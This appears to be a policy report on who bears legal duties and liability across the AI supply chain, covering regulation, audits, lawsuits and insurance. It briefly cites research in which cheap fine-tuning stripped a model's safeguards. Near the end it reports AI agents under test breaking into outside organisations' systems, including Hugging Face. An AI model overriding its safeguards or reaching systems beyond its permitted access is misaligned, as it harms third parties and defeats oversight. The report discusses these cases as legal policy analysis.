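| United Kingdom | Data protection duties if it handles applicants' data, plus whatever regulated customers demand |
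| White House Accord | None, because it did not sign |

The same firm therefore has no duties under laws based on computing power, but potentially heavy ones under laws based on the product's purpose. In the EU, if the firm sold only the adapted model, the company that built the hiring agent would become the provider of the system, and the firm would have to agree in writing with that company on what help to give it.

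### Duties without the knowledge to meet them

The law can assign a duty to a company that lacks the knowledge or control to meet it. Firms that adapt models are especially exposed to this risk. They work closest to where harm occurs, but Reed and colleagues find that they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

The EU addresses this problem in the new wording of Article 25, which provides for written agreements, testing access and fines. This is an improvement because a vendor can cite a legal duty when a laboratory refuses to share information. It helps the employer less, because the employer is not party to the agreement between vendor and laboratory and still depends on the vendor's instructions. Until December 2027, the vendor also has to rely on model documentation and its bargaining power.

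### Changes that thresholds miss

A modification can be dangerous without using much computing power. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20.

The Commission says that not every change should create a new model provider. According to its guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, only changes in a model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" should do so. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the assessment is case by case, and that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold. Computing power is also relatively easy to measure. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a spokesperson made this point about the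 Commission's similar test for whether a model is general-purpose.

This is a reasonable way to spare thousands of small firms unnecessary paperwork, and the high-risk rules still apply to a firm that sells a hiring agent. But someone who strips a model's safeguards with little compute and publishes it for general use can fall outside both sets of rules, because they are far below the compute threshold and have not chosen a high-risk purpose. The Commission could still find the change significant, but only if it learned of it.

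Modifications to finished systems raise a similar difficulty. CERRE points out that AI systems change often. A vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months needs to know which replacements count as substantial modifications, but the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

### Overlapping rules

A vendor that sells across Europe may have to follow the AI Act, data protection law and rules for its customers' sectors. In the United States, it may face different requirements in each state. Meeting similar duties in different formats takes staff time without necessarily making anyone safer.

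The European Union has tried to reduce the duplication. Deployers can refer to an existing data protection assessment when they assess effects on rights, and the Commission can limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. In the United States, New York's decision to copy much of California's law helps large developers but not vendors of hiring tools. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must still comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

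The Trump administration would prefer to avoid most such rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cooperation can start faster than legislation, but it leaves out the vendors, employers and applicants who were not involved.

### Who enforces the rules

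A legal duty has little effect if nobody checks compliance. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year and to publish a summary of the results. Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or does not use such tools.

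The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors had found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Under EU law, the AI Office can carry out inspections, access AI systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The law promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

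The AI Office will not supervise most hiring agents. It supervises a system built on a general-purpose model mainly when the same corporate group made both, so if the laboratory sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority supervises a vendor that builds on the laboratory's model, and the slow creation of these authorities was one reason for the delay. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system that the AI Office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

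### Who pays the auditor

Laws require outside audits less often than the attention audits get might suggest. Under the EU's high-risk rules, the hiring vendor can assess its own product, because only one of the listed uses, biometric systems such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. California requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but does not make them hire any.

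Where audits do happen, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client. An experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this strongly affects audit results. Duflo and colleagues assigned environmental auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had others check some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the plants to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

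Pollution is easier to measure than a model's safety, so the effect in AI could be smaller. The design would still be worth copying. The European Union has adopted part of it for the few systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment. The provider pays the assessor directly, but the Commission assigns the work and can take it away if the assessor does it badly.

The White House Accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but it leaves the companies to hire their own. They could make the arrangement more credible by publishing the auditor's fees and terms.

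## Who pays after harm

A fine punishes a company but does not compensate the people it harmed. They usually have to bring a claim, and the law they rely on affects which company they can claim against and what they have to prove.

Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. Product liability makes manufacturers and some sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. This liability is often strict, meaning the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If several parties are liable, joint liability lets the claimant collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share.

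### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this caused a loss. In a product liability case, the claimant has to show a defect instead of carelessness. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The second test involves much of the same argument about whether the company was careful enough.

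If the applicant with the career gap sues for negligence, her only evidence at the start is a rejection email. Three companies hold the rest, and they can blame one another. Even if she proves the ranking was unfair, she still has to show that a fair one would probably have got her further in the hiring process.

Discrimination law may suit her better, because in the United States and the EU a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended it. But a career gap is not a protected characteristic, so she would have to show that penalising gaps harms women more than men, which requires figures only the employer has.

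Cost can keep people from bringing a claim. If an applicant has lost $20,000 and an expert would charge $60,000 to examine the AI agent, it makes no sense for her to sue alone. If 500 applicants split the expert's fee, each pays $120.

Companies do not always hand over evidence when they should. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla told the claimants in a fatal crash case that certain data did not exist, that an independent researcher then recovered it, and that the judge penalised the company for "willful" violations.

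AI agents may make the evidence even harder to follow. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent dividing one person's task among thousands of other agents. Afterwards, it is hard to determine which agent made the decision that caused the harm.

### Whom claimants have sued

Claimants have brought cases against companies at several points in the supply chain.

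| Case | Defendant's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Deployer | The tribunal awarded about C$812 in February 2024 |
| Mobley v. Workday | Vendor | The court let an age discrimination claim proceed for a large group in May 2025 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Product maker and alleged component supplier | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google | Operator of an AI search feature | The court granted an interim injunction in May 2026 |
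| Benavides v. Tesla | Manufacturer | The jury awarded $243 million in August 2025, and Tesla appealed |

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim the discount after their trip. Moffatt did so, and the airline refused his claim. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

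Schneier, a security specialist, thinks the case could become a precedent for holding companies to a duty of care over their chatbots. The reasoning is persuasive, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the case did not settle whether the airline could recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier.

Mobley v. Workday is the closest of these cases to the hiring example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that its software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting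 others. The judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

In May 2025, the judge let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, which makes it far easier to pay for experts. A vendor can no longer safely assume that only its customers will be sued, although neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology for the product and helped to build it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims that alleged design faults, and allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component.

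The component claim relied partly on the allegation that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A laboratory that only sells access to a model might therefore be harder to sue than one whose engineers help a customer build the product. The Garcia case was settled, so no court will decide this point in it.

### Google's AI summaries

Google's search engine can answer a query with an AI-written summary above the usual links. In January 2026, some of these summaries connected two Munich publishers to subscription scams. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is temporary, awards no damages and does not depend on Google being at fault.

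Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court replied that the summary contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. The owners of those pages had never made the claims, so if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue. The court also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

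The summaries were labelled as AI-generated, but the court found no sign in the text that it might be unreliable. A clearer warning could make a difference in another case, although the court also held that a reader's ability to check a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it.

The ruling may be narrower than it appears. The court considered whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. PPC Land reports that a search eight days after the first complaint still produced a similar summary. Google both built and ran the AI feature, so the case offers little guidance on how a separate laboratory and deployer would share liability.

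In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability for companies that put generative AI between themselves and the public. A Frankfurt court had accepted such liability in principle, and courts in Hamburg and Hamm had reached similar results under other laws. But on 1 June, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites and that the operator only provides the technical framework.

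The Berlin case involved different laws, so both rulings could stand, but the two courts disagree about how users read an AI summary. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, which may settle some of this. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google also planned to appeal the Munich ruling.

### How a Florida jury divided $129 million

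Benavides v. Tesla is an example of a case in which a user and a manufacturer were both at fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

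The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for the parked vehicle. On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports compensation of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million.

Florida generally uses proportionate liability, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million in compensatory damages, or $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the car news site CarComplaints. McGee's share was $86.43 million, but the verdict did not require him to pay it because he had already settled with the claimants and was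 not a defendant.

The next table ignores that settlement and shows who would pay the compensation under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| Rule and situation | Tesla pays | Driver pays | Claimants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, both can pay | 42.57 | 86.43 | 129.00 |
| Proportionate, driver cannot pay | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
| Joint, both can pay | 42.57 in the end | 86.43 in the end | 129.00 |
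| Joint, driver cannot pay | 129.00 | 0 | 129.00 |

If Tesla and the driver can both pay, the choice between proportionate and joint liability doesn't change what each finally pays. If the driver has no money, proportionate liability leaves the claimants without his two-thirds share of the compensatory damages, while joint liability makes Tesla cover it. Tesla would then pay $329 million, including the punitive damages.

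Joint liability is hard on a company that played a small part. If the jury had found Tesla only 5% responsible, it would have owed $6.45 million under proportionate liability but could have had to pay the full $129 million under joint liability. But under proportionate liability, the claimants, who were 0% responsible, bear the loss when a defendant cannot pay.

It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most US states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing.

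### What the appeal could change

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending.

The Chamber, a business federation, argues in its brief that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product. The Chamber also says the verdict penalises Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding more, which could discourage companies from adding any. However, limiting where Autopilot works is partly a change to that feature rather than an additional one, and Tesla decided where drivers could use it.

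Tesla also relied on the warnings in its manual. According to CarComplaints, the judge thought these were closer to instructions than warnings and that the driver might have had trouble reading them. A vendor could face similar objections if it relies on a line in its manual to stop employers from rejecting applicants without reading their applications.

Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be $387 million if the court used the full $129 million in compensation, so the award would stand, but only $127.71 million if it used Tesla's share. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages, or at most no more than its share of the compensation.

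| Result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200.00m | $242.57m |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | 0 | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Without punitive damages, it would have owed less than the settlement amount.

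### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI, whether installed by the customer or used online. It excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

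A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must pass by the same deadline. If a country misses it, claimants there may have to rely on the old law, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Claimants and companies therefore need to check the law in each country where a product is sold.

Liability under the directive is strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

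The directive suits supply chains fairly well. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a claimant could sue both a laboratory and a vendor. They are jointly liable, and they cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. If a product defect and another person's mistake both contribute to an accident, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A bystander in a European version of the Benavides case could therefore recover full compensation from the manufacturer. However, European courts usually award much smaller sums, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

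However, the directive would not help the rejected applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It also applies to manufacturers and others who supply the product, so an employer that only uses an agent would not normally be liable under it.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

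A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap by helping people bring fault-based claims. It gave discrimination in recruitment as one example. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

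The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, now want new liability rules, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says there that recent incidents have exposed gaps in the protection of people and businesses. In some of these incidents, AI agents that laboratories were testing reportedly got into outside organisations' systems.

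Such an organisation could not use the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can claim under it. A model still in testing also may not be on the market, as the directive requires. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may help prevent harm, but as the Munich court observed, it only lets an injured party complain to an authority, so compensation still has to come from other laws.

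### Strict liability, fault or the user's instruction

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when they cannot see how it built the model. The developer can spread the cost of compensation across its customers by raising prices. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model. A model that ranks job applicants badly may write excellent software, and its developer may have warned customers not to use it for hiring. If developers had to pay for every harmful use, they would in effect be forced to insure customers against the customers' own mistakes.

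Fault-based rules avoid this and give companies a reason to follow good practice, because following it is a defence. But they work badly if only the company has the evidence of its carelessness. Disclosure orders and presumptions like those the EU proposed would help, because a company that kept good records could still defend itself.

Schneier prefers to treat an AI agent like a human agent and hold whoever deploys it responsible. A company that would be liable for its human writers' mistakes should not escape liability by replacing them with AI. Under this approach, claimants would also know whom to sue.

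The cost could be large. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary. Most errors also do no harm, but even a tiny share of harmful ones would add up to a lot of claims.

Making liability follow the instruction works less well for consumers. If someone tells a shopping agent to buy a cheap return flight and it buys two, the customer pays for both, although only the companies behind the agent could have prevented the mistake. Users should be liable for their instructions only as far as they could see and control what the agent would do. Someone who tells an agent to commit fraud should be liable for the fraud, but a recruiter who tells one to rank applicants has not asked it to discriminate.

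Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues suggest sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, much as medieval English law distinguished dogs from wolves. The "wolves" are dangerous systems without an accountable owner, and Farrar's example is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI clearly owned those agents, so the example is better evidence for holding developers liable during testing than for the claim that some dangerous systems have no accountable owner.

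The most practical arrangement is probably to let people outside the supply chain claim against the deployer, and let the deployer recover from its suppliers. Strict liability for defective products can also cover physical injuries. The weakness of relying on claims against the deployer is that a small one may be unable to pay. Joint liability or compulsory insurance would help.

### What insurers cover

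Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so it can be unclear whether they cover a claim involving it. Insurers have begun to clarify this, often by excluding AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

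Insurers worry that one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 employers, each with a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 a year, costing $5 million, and the total will not vary much. If all the employers use the same model and one bad update causes every claim, the average cost is still $5 million a year, but there is a 1% chance of a $500 million bill. The insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve, or limit how many employers using the same model it covers.

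Insurers also have an interest in how the courts assign liability. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write over 67% of Florida's commercial insurance, is one of the groups behind the Chamber's brief for Tesla.

Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy may pay out only if the tool has deteriorated since the insurer assessed it, so it might not cover a hiring agent that was unfair from the first day.

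Employment practices insurance can cover discrimination claims, but an employer should check whether its policy excludes AI-related claims and whether it applies when a vendor's software made the decision. Punitive damages are often uninsurable. Florida, for example, generally bars companies from insuring against punitive damages for their own misconduct.

The employer should also ask to see the vendor's insurance policy. A vendor's promise to cover discrimination claims is worth little if the policy excludes them and the vendor doesn't have the money to pay them itself.
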